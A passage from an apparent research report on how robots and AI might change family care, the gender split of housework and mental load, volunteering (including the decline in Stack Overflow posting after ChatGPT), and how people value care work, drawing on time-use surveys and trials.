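None of the results above include the hours or strain of family carers. The Japanese surveys covered paid staff, and the PARO and Pepper trials reported only on residents. This is a large gap because most people who need care are not in institutions.

A few studies have come closer. *Use of a Therapeutic, Socially Assistive Pet Robot (PARO) in Improving Mood* is the plan for a trial with 40 older Chinese people with dementia who lived in the community. The trial compared PARO with other group activities and included a standard questionnaire on carers' burden. But the sessions took place in a day hospital for half an hour a week over six weeks. Relatives might benefit from that half-hour whichever activity the hospital provided, and the trial could not show what a robot does in the family's home.

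Eggleston and colleagues also cite a survey of family carers in Hungary, who were willing to use robots and most wanted help with moving the person, daily tasks and emergency calls. They were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. These opinions are about hypothetical robots, but they suggest that relatives want help with strain and safety more than they want a companion for the person they look after.

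Results from nursing homes may not carry over to families because the work is organised differently. In the lifting example, the machine saved time by freeing the second worker. A daughter who looks after her father usually has no one to help her lift him. If she can move him in four minutes by hand and six with a machine, the machine slows her down. She may still want it, because one bad lift could injure her back and leave both of them needing help.

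Monitoring also works differently at home. A night worker in a nursing home may be responsible for dozens of people, so a sensor that replaces some of the rounds can save a lot of walking. A carer at home has one person to watch and needs sleep. Suppose she gets up three times a night to check on her father, who needs help once. With a perfect sensor she would get up only once, but with one that also gave two false alarms she would still get up three times. Even that sensor could help if she had been lying awake listening for him, provided she trusts it to go off when he needs her.

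A nursing home can also train its staff, share one machine among many residents and call a technician. When a family's lifting machine breaks down on a Sunday, the carer has to manage alone. Private homes also vary more than institutions do, and some have narrow doors, stairs or carpets. Many Japanese nursing homes lack adequate manuals for their equipment even though they have paid managers to provide them, so families would probably need more help than a machine delivered with a leaflet.

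Companion robots could save carers only a little time unless people use them far more than they did in the trials. Americans who care only for someone in their own household spend an average of 22 hours a week doing so. PARO sessions took 45 minutes a week, so a carer who could leave the house during every session would gain about 3 per cent of that time, and leaving would be unwise with many people who have dementia. Pepper's sessions totalled up to nine hours a week, but with a researcher on call.

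Companies now sell devices for older people's homes, such as ElliQ and Hyodol. Users reporting in a survey that they feel less lonely would not be enough to show that such a device works, especially if its maker or a sponsor ran the survey. Somebody has to deliver the device, explain it and phone to follow up, and a lonely person may enjoy the calls. A fair trial would give the comparison group the same visits and calls without the device. It would also ask relatives to keep time diaries, including nights and hours on call, for at least several months.

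Better equipment could even increase unpaid care. A machine that makes lifting safe might let a father stay at home for another year instead of moving to a nursing home. His daughter would then provide a year of care that paid staff would otherwise have given. Both of them may prefer this, but a study that measured only the minutes saved per lift would show the machine reducing her work, even though it had added hundreds of hours.

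Robots in nursing homes could reduce the daily care that relatives provide, if they let short-staffed homes open more beds. In the 2020 and 2022 surveys, homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also looked after more residents. This evidence is weak, because the same homes had longer waiting lists and may just have been popular and had money to spend. But Japan's long-stay nursing homes were about 97 per cent full, so extra places would probably be filled, and each could save a relative far more hours of care than a robotic seal at home.

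## Would automation even out housework between women and men?

Women do most of the unpaid work, so machines that took over half of it would free more of women's time than men's. But the division would not necessarily become fairer, because if a robot halved both partners' chores, the woman would still do the same share of a smaller total. For her share to fall much, the couple would also have to change who does what.

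### Minutes and shares

Hertog and colleagues found that Japanese women aged 20 to 59 average 292 minutes of unpaid work on a weekday, and men 53. If automation cut the time spent on every task by 55 per cent, the middle of their forecast range, women would do 131 minutes and men 24. The gap would shrink from 239 minutes to about 108, but women would still do 85 per cent of the work.

If women do W minutes and men M, and machines remove a fraction a of women's work and b of men's, women's share becomes

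s = W(1 − a) / [W(1 − a) + M(1 − b)]

Automation lowers women's share of the remaining unpaid work only if they do a larger share of the automated task (a) than of unpaid work as a whole (b). Japanese women do 85 per cent of the total, so automating a chore of which they do 80 per cent would raise their share of the rest.

Childcare matters a lot because in most forecasts machines do little of it. It takes up 25 per cent of Japanese women's unpaid time and 30 per cent of Japanese men's, compared with 26 per cent of British women's and 18 per cent of British men's. The table compares the uniform cut with two other cuts. One removes 70 per cent of other unpaid work and 8 per cent of childcare, which is close to Frey and Osborne's scores. The other removes everything except childcare.

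| Minutes per weekday | Women | Men | Gap | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, now | 292 | 53 | 239 | 85% |
| – uniform 55% cut | 131 | 24 | 108 | 85% |
| – 70% of other work, 8% of childcare | 133 | 26 | 107 | 84% |
| – everything except childcare | 73 | 16 | 57 | 82% |
| UK, now | 290 | 141 | 149 | 67% |
| – uniform 55% cut | 131 | 63 | 67 | 67% |
| – 70% of other work, 8% of childcare | 134 | 58 | 76 | 70% |
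| – everything except childcare | 75 | 25 | 50 | 75% |

In Britain, women's share rises in the last two cases because more of men's unpaid work is of the kind machines could do. British women would still save more time than men. (Weekday figures also make the division look more uneven than it is over a whole week. With weekends included, women do about 80 per cent of unpaid work in Japan and 65 per cent in the UK.)

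The effect also depends on which chores are automated first. American women did 60 per cent of household activities in 2025. A machine that did all the laundry would cut their share of the remaining work to 58 per cent, while one that did all the lawn and garden care would raise it to 63 per cent. Robot mowers are already on sale, but laundry robots are mostly still in laboratories.

Machines alone are unlikely to produce an equal split. If Japanese men's unpaid work stayed at 53 minutes, machines would have to remove 82 per cent of Japanese women's unpaid work to make the two equal.

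### Why women do more of it

All these calculations assume that couples would keep dividing each task as they do now. Whether they would depends on why they divide tasks that way, and researchers have three main explanations.

Becker attributes the division of housework to relative wages. The partner who earns less gives up less pay by staying home, so that partner specialises in housework. If chores take less time, the lower earner eventually has time for a job, and experience in the job may raise her pay and weaken the case for specialising. But automation could at first make the split less equal. Suppose a family needs 40 hours of housework a week, of which the wife does 30 and the husband 10. In the strictest version of the theory, he helps only because she has no more time. A machine that saves 10 hours would then replace his 10 hours, and her share would rise from 75 to 100 per cent.

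On the bargaining explanation, each partner's say depends on how well they could manage alone. Automating chores could strengthen either partner's position. A husband who relies on his wife's cooking would need her less if he had a robot that cooked, while a wife who used the saved time to take a job would have her own income. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction unless we know who controls the machine, the money and the freed time.

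Some evidence fits both theories. *Successful career women still shoulder the majority of the mental load* (University of Bath, 2025) reports a survey of 2,133 American parents living with a partner of the opposite sex. Mothers who earned more than $100,000 reported 30 per cent less childcare and 17 per cent less housework than mothers on lower incomes. Their time is worth more in wages, which fits one theory, and they may have more say at home, which fits the other. They may also pay for more help. A windfall that only the wife controls would be a better test, because it would strengthen her position without changing her wage.

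The third explanation is gender norms. Sociologists use "doing gender" to mean acting out shared ideas of what men and women should do. If a couple regards laundry as her job, she will probably run the laundry robot. The Bath survey supports the norms explanation for planning and organising. Fathers with jobs reported doing 29 per cent less of this work than fathers without jobs, but mothers reported the same amount whether or not they had a job and whatever they earned. If wages and bargaining power explained who does this work, they should have affected mothers too.

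King's College London's *Remote work can reduce the childcare gap* (2025) describes more direct evidence in a study of German parents from 2008 to 2021. Fathers who worked from home did more childcare if they saw domestic work as a shared responsibility, but not if they held traditional views.

Norms can also change without new machines. *The gender convergence restarts, led by dads* (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2026) summarises Ariel Binder's study of American time diaries from before and after the pandemic. Among couples with a child under 6, the gap between mothers' and fathers' housework and childcare fell from 18.6 to 14.8 hours a week in about five years, almost entirely because fathers did more. Changes in men's jobs and the spread of remote work explained very little of the overall shift. Binder suggests that fathers may now value time at home more, though the study can't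 prove it. A machine that cut both parents' work by 20 per cent would have narrowed the gap by about as much, but it would not have reduced mothers' share of the work, as fathers' extra hours did.

### What happened when husbands worked from home

Remote work is a useful test of what couples do when one partner's time at home becomes more flexible. In *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply*, Di Filippo, Escobar and Facal (2026) studied married American couples with a child aged 8 or under. They called a husband's occupation "exposed" if the share of its job adverts offering remote or hybrid work rose by at least the median amount between 2019 and 2023–24. They then used census surveys from 2013 to 2024 to compare how work changed after 2020 for wives whose husbands were in exposed occupations and for other wives. This comparison shows the effect of husbands' remote work only if both groups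 of wives would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Husbands in exposed occupations became 12 percentage points more likely to work entirely from home. Their weekly hours and earnings didn't change. Their wives, if employed, worked about 28 minutes more a week, on an average of 36 hours, and earned about 5 per cent more. The share of wives working part-time fell by 2.4 percentage points from 28 per cent. But wives without a job were no more likely to take one.

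Couples often have similar jobs, so some of these wives may have increased their hours because they could work from home themselves. But women whose college subject made remote work unlikely increased their hours by about as much, which suggests that the increase came from having their husbands at home.

Time diaries suggest that wives in exposed couples spent about 35 minutes a day less on childcare as a main activity and about half an hour less on housework. Husbands did no more housework, but they did about 14 minutes a day more childcare while working at their jobs. Di Filippo and colleagues calculate that the gap in childcare time between wives and husbands narrowed by 11 per cent. Families also used daycare less.

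The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. The same diaries imply that wives did 85 minutes more paid work a day, or about ten hours a week, while the much larger census survey shows an increase of under half an hour a week. The diary sample is probably too small to measure the size of the changes reliably.

The result also shows a limit on what robots could do. Husbands in exposed occupations saved only about four minutes a day of commuting on average, so they had little extra time, but their wives gained a second adult in the house. A robot that cleans the kitchen but can't be left in charge of a toddler would save more time but might be less help to a mother who needs someone to watch her child until her shift ends.

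Australian men who worked mostly from home did more unpaid work. *Working From Home and Gendered Labour Time* (Craig, Mooi-Reci and Zilio, 2026) followed the same people over time in couples where both partners had jobs. In 2022–23, doing more than 60 per cent of paid hours at home was associated with 4.1 more hours of unpaid work a week for men and 3.8 for women, compared with working entirely on site. Before 2020, the increase was 2.4 hours for men and 4.4 for women. Participants recalled the previous week instead of keeping diaries.

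In these estimates, how a couple splits unpaid work depends on which partner works from home. Among people who worked on site, women averaged 30 hours of unpaid work and men 20, so women did 60 per cent. The woman's share would fall to about 55 per cent if only the man moved to working mostly at home, and rise to 63 per cent if only she did. If both did, her share would be 58 per cent, and together they would do about eight more hours of unpaid work.

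Fathers may also have reason to avoid remote work. Yuan and Chung report in *Fatherhood and remote working* that fathers who work from home face a stronger career penalty than any other group of workers. A family that loses part of the father's pay or promotion prospects may decide the mother should be the one at home.

### Who carries the mental load?

Women and men divide mental work as well as chores. In *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), Daminger splits this mental load into anticipating needs, identifying options, deciding and monitoring progress. For a child's birthday party, that means remembering that the date is near, finding places to hold it, choosing one and checking who has replied. The women in her study did more of this work overall, especially anticipating and monitoring. Women and men took part about equally in deciding, the step most closely linked to power.

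In the University of Bath survey, mothers reported an average of 13.7 mental tasks and fathers 8.2. However, self-reported counts may be inaccurate. *Mothers report taking the brunt of household mental load* (Reynolds, 2025) describes an earlier survey of American parents by Weeks and Ruppanner (2024), in which mothers said they handled 7 out of 10 tasks and fathers said they handled 4.5, making a total of 11.5. Partners may share some tasks, but some parents probably also claim too much credit or fail to notice what the other does. *Beyond Time* (2025) questioned both partners in 415 Italian couples and found that they differed in how far they recognised the mental load as well as in how much they carried.

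Researchers writing for USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, found that couples divided cognitive housework, such as planning, more unequally than physical housework, and that the imbalance seemed to harm women's mental health.

An AI assistant could take over some of this work. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) describes mothers who use chatbots as personal assistants and companies that market such products to overwhelmed mothers. But a chatbot that only answers questions helps mostly with identifying options, such as party venues or recipes, while women do a particularly large share of the anticipating and monitoring.

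The assistant's design could affect which parent does the remaining work. If only the mother's account receives emails about the children, the assistant reminds her about a dentist appointment, and she has to ask the father to go. If it reminds him directly and follows up with him, she can stop checking whether he has done it. A column in the Butler Eagle, an American newspaper, similarly says that handing the nagging to an app might reduce tension within couples.

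In *The Domestic Operating System*, Frampton, Gould and Cox (2026) surveyed 50 people about the digital tools they use to run their households. Respondents described family management as a joint effort, but most of their tools suited a single user. They found it hardest to delegate decisions about the family's values, such as how to discipline children. Software can reorder the groceries, but somebody still has to weigh cost against health and decide what the family should eat. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the study didn't test newer AI agents.

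### Who uses AI, and who looks after the machines?

If men used AI much more than women, they might also save more time with it. Early surveys found a clear gap in use, but it has narrowed.

| Place and date | Use of AI | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2023–24 | Personal use at least weekly | 20.9% | 15.5% |
| 35 European countries, 2024 | Any use at work | 13.8% | 9.7% |
| US, 2024 | Ever use a chatbot | 39% | 28% |
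| US, February 2026 | Ever use a chatbot | 50% | 47% |
| US, February 2026 | Use a chatbot daily | 27% | 20% |

The American figures come from Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), which changed the wording of its question slightly between the two surveys. It found that men and women were equally likely to use ChatGPT. OpenAI has estimated the gender balance of ChatGPT's users from their first names. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) reports that up to 80 per cent of users were male just after the launch, but women slightly outnumbered men by June 2025. First names are a rough guide to gender, but both sources show the same trend.

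The remaining difference between women and men is mostly in how often they use AI. Stephany and Duszynski analysed the British data in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) and found a wider gap among people worried about AI's effects on society, such as harm to mental health or the environment. They argue that women's caution may be a reasonable response to those risks. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the European gap in AI use at work remained between men and women in the same occupations, but it cites newer evidence of a much smaller difference by late 2025.

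Housework may be part of the reason. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found a gap between women and men in Italy that remained after accounting for other differences between them. It suggests that people learn new technology by trying it out in their spare time, and that Italian women have less spare time because they do more care and housework. If so, this work leaves women less time to learn to use the tools that could reduce it.

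None of these surveys shows who benefits at home. A woman who uses a chatbot every day to plan meals may save time but still be the one who plans them, and a man who uses one mainly for his job may do no more housework than before.

Household devices also create work, which researchers call digital housekeeping. It includes choosing, setting up and fixing the devices. Researchers at the Norwegian university OsloMet note that a robot vacuum may save a few hours of cleaning but needs more digital housekeeping than an ordinary vacuum. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about one in ten American adults has a robot vacuum with AI features. Women and men are about equally likely to have one, but this is little evidence of who empties it.

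Men seem to do more of the technical work. A fact sheet from the European research project SmartUp (2025) describes men as the usual "tech experts" in homes with smart devices and women as less involved in digital decisions. In Kaspersky's *Men and women differ over control and monitor of smart devices* (2023), 72 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women said they set up the devices at home, though Kaspersky sells security software and has an interest in the subject. However, *When Smart Technologies Enter Household Practices* (Aagaard, 2022), based on interviews in Danish smart homes, found that digital housekeeping also involves home decoration and cognitive work, which people more often associate with women.

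### Could machines change who does what?

Household robots may be one way to make the split more equal. Suppose a woman spends an hour a week vacuuming and her male partner does none. The couple buys a robot vacuum. She now spends 10 minutes a week clearing the floor for it, and he spends 20 minutes maintaining it. Her share of the floor cleaning falls from 100 per cent to a third. His maintenance counts as unpaid work because the couple could pay a technician to do it.

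Getting more men to do something around the house would close only part of the gap with women. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026) shows that 75 per cent of American men and 87 per cent of women did some household activity on an average day in 2025. Those men averaged 2.1 hours and those women 2.8. If as many men as women took part, but they still averaged 2.1 hours, the overall gap would shrink by a little under a third.

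There is a stronger case that automation would help women do more paid work. A woman who saves two and a half hours a day could spend them on a job even if her share of the chores stays the same. Hertog and colleagues calculate that, at most, automation could raise the share of Japanese women in the labour market from 72.8 to 80.8 per cent, close to Nordic levels. The remote-work results suggest a smaller effect, since wives who already had jobs worked a little more but those without jobs didn't start working. Some women may also see little reason to buy an expensive machine in order to work more, because Japanese women in their early forties with part-time or fixed-term jobs earn about 30 per cent less a year than those in regular jobs.

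New tasks could also fill the time saved, as they did after earlier machines arrived. The columnist in the Butler Eagle suggests that AI assistants could make parenting even more intensive. If mothers remain responsible for the children's schedules, they would probably do most of the extra organising.

Control of the devices can also do harm. Hertog and colleagues cite evidence that abusive partners have used household technology to terrorise their victims. A man who takes charge of the cameras and locks in such a home is doing more digital housekeeping, but that shouldn't count as progress towards equality.

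### Homes without running water

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rich countries, where homes have taps and cookers. A family that carries its water and gathers its firewood would save far more time with a nearby tap and a gas stove than with a chatbot. Where women do nearly all the carrying, a tap could also reduce their share of the work. Suppose a woman does seven hours of unpaid work a day, including two hours fetching water, and her husband does one and a half hours. If a tap in the yard saved her those two hours, her share would fall from 82 to 77 per cent.

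The rule about shares applies in any country, but the forecasts of 50 to 60 per cent savings don't, because they are based on British and Japanese diaries that include none of this work. The effect on paid work may differ too. In Peru, cheaper imported appliances were associated with more people in the labour force, but a woman in a village with few jobs might spend the saved hours farming, caring for children or resting. A tap also depends on a public water supply, which a couple can't buy for itself however it divides its money.

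## What could AI do to volunteering?

Unlike housework, volunteering is split almost equally between women and men, so AI is more likely to change how much people volunteer than who volunteers. AI could do some of the tasks volunteers do now, help volunteers get more done, or change how much free time people have. The clearest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free, where posting fell sharply after ChatGPT came out. There is much less evidence on whether AI helps charities or whether people with more free time would spend much of it volunteering.

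### How many people volunteer

Surveys separate formal volunteering, which people do through an organisation such as a food bank, from informal help, such as minding a neighbour's child. The American figures below come from *Volunteering and Civic Life in America* (2024), a summary by AmeriCorps, the federal agency for volunteering. The English figures come from the government's *Community and Engagement Survey 2025/26* (2026).

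| Place and period | Took part at least | Formal volunteering | Informal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, September 2022 to September 2023 | Once a year | 28% | 54% |
| England, 2025/26 | Once a year | 31% | 45% |
| England, 2025/26 | Once a month | 18% | 25% |

The American figures are no longer the newest, because the next round of the survey came out on 1 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau and AmeriCorps Release 2025 Civic Engagement and Volunteering Survey* (2026). Worldwide, UN Volunteers' *2026 State of the World’s Volunteerism Report* (2025) estimates that 34.5 per cent of working-age people, about 2.1 billion, volunteer in a given month. Helping other people directly is much more common than volunteering for an organisation.

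In England, monthly formal volunteering fell from 23 per cent in 2019/20 to 17 per cent in 2020/21, and reached a low of 16 per cent in 2023/24. In *Volunteering Levels in England remain at historic low*, Grotz (2025) saw this as a continuing decline rather than just a break during the pandemic. The rate has since risen a little. The American rate fell to 23.2 per cent in 2021 and recovered to 28.3 per cent in 2023, still 1.7 points below its level before the pandemic (U.S. Census Bureau, 2024). The steepest falls in both countries came before ChatGPT was released, so chatbots can't have caused them.

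Formal volunteers in the United States gave an estimated 4.99 billion hours in the year to September 2023. The mean was 70 hours each but the median was 24, so the half who gave least supplied at most 17 per cent of the total. Charities therefore depend heavily on a committed minority. Time diaries suggest a larger total. Their 2025 average of 0.12 hours a day comes to about 44 hours a year per person aged 15 or over, while the survey behind the 4.99 billion figure implies about 20. People may forget occasional volunteering when an interviewer asks about a whole year, or volunteers may be more willing than others to complete a diary interview.

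### Answering questions online

Software can most easily replace volunteers who contribute only text. To find out what ChatGPT did to Stack Overflow, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts before and after its release. Posting had already dropped from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. Six months after the release it was down to about 40,000. (The article calls this more than five years' worth of decline, but at the earlier pace of 7,000 a year it is about three.)

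Some of that fall might have happened anyway, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

1. They chose four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The other two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, for users in countries where ChatGPT was not officially available.
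2. They checked that posting on all five sites had followed similar trends before the release.
3. They measured how much further posting fell on Stack Overflow than on the other four.

By this measure, ChatGPT reduced posting by an average of 15 per cent over the six months, and by about 25 per cent by the end. The true effect may be larger, because the comparison sites probably lost some posts to ChatGPT too. Posting fell most for the most widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had the most training data. Layoffs at technology firms that winter would not obviously cause this pattern.

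Beginners and experts cut back by similar amounts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed. So ChatGPT wasn't just removing poor or repetitive questions.

It is less certain what this means for volunteers, because the count combines questions with answers. Programmers who ask ChatGPT instead of posting a question haven't given up volunteering, but they leave even willing volunteers with fewer questions to answer. Stack Overflow also banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022, in a policy cited by *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). Some people who had switched to writing with ChatGPT may have stopped posting because of the ban.

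The loss also affects people who never posted. Answers on Stack Overflow stay online for anyone who has the same problem later, but other people can't see an answer given in a private chat.

Wikipedia's volunteers seem to have kept editing about as much after ChatGPT's release as before, at least at first. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared twelve language editions and found no evidence that ChatGPT changed the number of edits or editors, although page views may have grown less in languages where it was available. Lyu and colleagues' *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) compared articles that resemble ChatGPT's output with articles that don't. The similar articles lost views relative to the others and may also have received fewer edits, particularly if they were new, but the result on edits was inconclusive.

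The two sites may differ because Wikipedia editors can contribute without waiting for someone to ask a question. The twelve-language study also suggests that editing is more social than reading. However, editors start out as readers, so losing readers now could mean fewer new editors in a few years. Lyu and colleagues warn that contributors may react more slowly than readers. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), which covers 25 years of the English edition, still describes the evidence as mixed. Research it reviews found that language models make it easier for new editors to start but also raise the standard of contributions.

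Most volunteering would be harder to shift to a chatbot, which can write a food bank's newsletter but can't hand out the food. In the American survey, 82 per cent of formal volunteers served entirely in person and 1 per cent entirely online. In the 2025 diaries from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, administrative and support work took roughly a quarter of volunteering time, and social service and care took a third.

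Translation and tutoring are closer to the Stack Overflow case. A refugee charity can get a letter translated in seconds, though someone who knows both languages should still check anything that goes into an asylum claim. Befriending is different because it involves more than conversation. A chatbot can talk at three in the morning, when no volunteer is available, but a visitor can notice that the fridge is empty, and part of the comfort comes from knowing that the visitor chose to be there.

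### Helping volunteers do more

AI could also make volunteers more productive. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) point out in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that a language model could help members of these communities answer a wider range of questions. AI might also help helpline volunteers answer more calls. Suppose 100 people ring one evening and the volunteers have 30 hours between them. If each call takes 20 minutes and the notes another 10, they can answer 60 callers. Software that cut the notes to 2 minutes would let them answer about 82.

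The helpline gains because it has more callers than it can answer. Demand for its help is elastic, in the sense used earlier for housework. A village newsletter that still comes out once a month would need less of its editor's time, and the editor might be glad or might feel less needed.

Volunteers can also leave more easily than paid staff, since they give up no wage. If software drafts the replies and volunteers only check them, some may find the work dull and stop coming. A tool that made each hour 25 per cent more productive but led volunteers to give a quarter fewer hours would reduce the charity's output by about 6 per cent. A helpline trial should therefore track how long volunteers stay with the charity and how callers fare, as well as minutes per call. It should also check what happens to callers' confidential information.

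AI could plausibly also improve how volunteers are matched with charities, by suggesting roles that fit a person's skills, free evenings and bus route. Points of Light, an American volunteering charity, believes that plenty of people want to volunteer and plenty of charities need them, and that the problem is connecting the two. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Points of Light to unveil new strategy* that the charity plans to double the number of American volunteers to 150 million by 2035.

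But if the number of volunteers doubled, and the 75 million newcomers each gave 24 hours a year, the current median, total hours would rise by only 36 per cent. Somebody would also have to train and supervise them. In 2025 the Trump administration cut thousands of jobs at AmeriCorps, and charities scrambled to replace the workers and funding they lost. A charity with no coordinator may be unable to reply to the extra applicants that software finds.

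### Would people give freed time to the community?

If AI shortened the working week or took over chores, people would have more time to volunteer. The English survey gives some idea of whether they would spend it volunteering.

| Share who took part at least monthly, England, 2025/26 | Formal volunteering | Informal help |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone aged 16 and over | 18% | 25% |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 12% | 21% |
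| Aged 35 to 49 | 17% | 22% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 19% | 24% |
| Aged 65 to 74 | 25% | 29% |
| Aged 75 and over | 24% | 30% |
| Never worked or long-term unemployed | 14% | 27% |

People aged 65 to 74, most of whom have retired, are about one and a half times as likely to volunteer formally as people aged 35 to 49. This fits the idea that people volunteer more when they have more free time, although that generation may have volunteered more all along. A study that followed the same people into retirement would be better evidence.

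Free time alone is not enough to make people volunteer. People who have never worked or are long-term unemployed do less formal volunteering than average and only slightly more informal helping. Some of them are probably ill or caring for relatives, and so have less free time than their lack of a job implies. People in higher managerial and professional jobs have a formal volunteering rate of 23 per cent, although many work long hours.

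Retired people usually have a steady income, whereas someone who has lost a job may be short of money and looking for work. People also get asked to help at work. In the American survey, 40 per cent of employed people said their workplace had encouraged them to volunteer or give to charity. I therefore expect a shorter week on full pay to do more for volunteering than the same number of hours lost through redundancy.

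Most of the time AI frees would probably go to leisure. Americans averaged 5.16 hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, including 2.61 hours of television. If they split an extra free hour between leisure and volunteering in the current proportions, volunteering would get 1.4 minutes of it. That would be a rise of nearly a fifth, because they now average only about seven minutes a day. In the Great Recession, education, health care and civic activities together took a larger share, about an eighth of the lost working hours, but that figure covers much more than volunteering.

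### What an hour of volunteering is worth

The NonProfit Times' *Value Of A Volunteer Hour Jumped To $36.14 For 2025* (2026) reports a standard American estimate of what a volunteer's hour is worth. By that measure, a chatbot that tutors a child for a few cents looks like a bargain. But the tutor may also learn to explain things, meet other families and come to trust them, and the price of an hour's work leaves this out. A fuller account of replacing the tutor would be

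gain = (y′ − c) − (y + b) + t

where y is the value of the volunteer's help, y′ the value of the software's help, c its cost, b the extra benefit to the volunteer and the community, and t the value of whatever the volunteer does instead. Suppose that y is $36, y′ is $30, c is $1 and b is $12. If the tutor moves to another equally useful volunteer job, t is $48 and the replacement gains $29. If the tutor stays at home and watches television, which is worth $10 to him, it loses $9.

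The size of b is very uncertain. AmeriCorps finds that volunteers are much more likely than other people to belong to groups and give to charity, but sociable people may do all three. *Coding Alone*, a study of the software platform GitHub, tracks the same people over time. As they did more AI-assisted work, their output became less closely tied to taking part in public reviews and discussions. Exchanges with new contacts declined too, though more moderately. Much of the work on GitHub is paid, so this is only a hint of what might happen to ties among volunteers.

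The evidence on well-being has a similar weakness. In England's least deprived areas, 24 per cent of people volunteer formally every month, compared with 13 per cent in the most deprived, so volunteers would probably look happier than other people even if volunteering did nothing for them. UN Volunteers concludes that volunteering can build confidence and resilience but can also cause stress, and that most of the research comes from richer countries. A charity with more applicants than places could learn more by choosing volunteers by lot, then asking both those chosen and those turned away how they were a year later. That would show what volunteering does for people who want to do it, but the effect may be different for someone who turned to it after losing a job.

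## Would people lose something they value in housework and care?

A volunteer replaced by software may lose friendships and a sense of purpose, and people could lose something similar at home. Surveys of how people feel during particular activities suggest that few would miss cleaning. Caring for children or adults is harder to judge, because it can be tiring or unpleasant and still matter a great deal to the carer. The person receiving care also has interests, which can conflict with the carer's.

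### How housework and care feel

Time diaries can record feelings as well as hours. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues introduced one way to do this, the Day Reconstruction Method, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). People divide the previous day into episodes, note what they were doing and with whom, and rate how strongly they felt several emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The study covered 909 employed women in Texas.

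People rate an activity differently when asked about particular episodes than when asked about it in general. Krueger, Kahneman, Schkade and colleagues (2009), in *National Time Accounting*, compared the two kinds of rating for 13 activities. Childcare ranked second when researchers asked a separate group of women in Texas how much they liked each activity, but ninth for enjoyment in the diaries. Kahneman and Krueger (2006) suggest that the general question reminds parents that children are a valued part of their lives, and that some parents feel pressure to say they enjoy looking after them. But the general answer may also contain some truth that the diaries miss, because a mother can be bored for most of an afternoon at the playground and still be right that she would hate to hand those afternoons to somebody else.

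The next table comes from a telephone version of the method, which covered 3,982 Americans in 2006. The last column gives the share of time when people felt stress, sadness or pain more strongly than happiness.

| Activity | Happiness (0–6) | Stress (0–6) | Unpleasant time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare | 4.63 | 1.76 | 16% |
| Cooking and cleanup | 4.02 | 1.58 | 19% |
| Cleaning, laundry and similar housework | 3.55 | 1.46 | 24% |
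| Household management | 3.50 | 1.85 | 28% |
| Care of adults | 3.54 | 1.89 | 34% |
| Watching television | 3.91 | 1.17 | 18% |
| Paid work | 3.80 | 2.37 | 27% |

Household management, such as planning and paperwork, was more stressful than cleaning and no more pleasant. This is encouraging because AI software can already help with such work.

Care of adults had the highest share of unpleasant time of any activity in the survey, but the figure rests on only 67 episodes, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 45 per cent. *General and proximal associations between unpaid eldercare, time constraints and subjective well-being* (Lam and García-Román, 2017) also found that Americans who care for an older person report more stress and less happiness than people who don't. Some of this unhappiness probably comes from the person's illness, which a machine that helps with the work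 wouldn't cure. In the 2006 survey, people felt more than twice as much sadness while caring for an adult as they did on average.

The two surveys gave different results for childcare. Among the women in Texas, the strongest feeling was negative for 20 per cent of the time they spent on childcare, compared with 16 per cent for housework. The difference between the surveys may be partly because the Texas study measured feeling hassled, frustrated and angry, as a parent easily can when a toddler refuses to put on shoes. The telephone survey covered only stress, sadness and pain.

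### Where pleasure and meaning part ways

Neither survey had a question about whether an activity felt meaningful. The American Time Use Survey did in 2010, 2012, 2013 and 2021, as part of a set of extra questions called the well-being module. Interviewers picked three activities from each person's diary and asked how happy, tired, stressed and sad the person had felt, how much pain they had been in, and how meaningful they had found the activity.

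The figures for parents below come from Wang (2013), *Parents' Time with Kids More Rewarding Than Paid Work*, which used the 2010 module. The figures for carers come from Pew Research Center's *Adult caregiving often seen as very meaningful by those who do it*, which used the next two modules.

| Share of activities rated | Very meaningful | Very happy | Very tiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare (parents) | 62% | 35% | 12% |
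| Leisure (parents) | 59% | 41% | 5% |
| Housework (parents) | 43% | 21% | 7% |
| Paid work (parents) | 36% | 19% | 5% |
| Care of adults (carers) | 47% | 32% | 8% |

Parents found childcare less pleasant and much more tiring than leisure, but slightly more meaningful. Carers of adults rated 47 per cent of their caring as very meaningful, compared with 34 per cent of their leisure. *The Measure Matters* (Dolan, Kudrna and Stone, 2016) analysed ratings of more than 64,000 activities and found that meaning was somewhat related to happiness but almost unrelated to stress, tiredness, sadness and pain. Knowing that a task is unpleasant is therefore very little help in predicting whether people would miss it.

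Care looks even better in the newest module, from 2021. Burchfiel's *Life With Kids Is Better* reports that adults aged 25 to 50 gave the top happiness score to 45 per cent of their time caring for household members and 32 per cent of their time socialising and relaxing. Burchfiel works for the Institute for Family Studies, which wants to encourage family life, but acknowledges that the pandemic may have made children's company unusually welcome.

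In the same data, people were more likely to find chores highly meaningful when their children were present. Some of the meaning of cooking may therefore come from the children's company, which a family could keep if a robot did the chopping. But parents often choose when to have a child with them, and they may do so for chores they already like.

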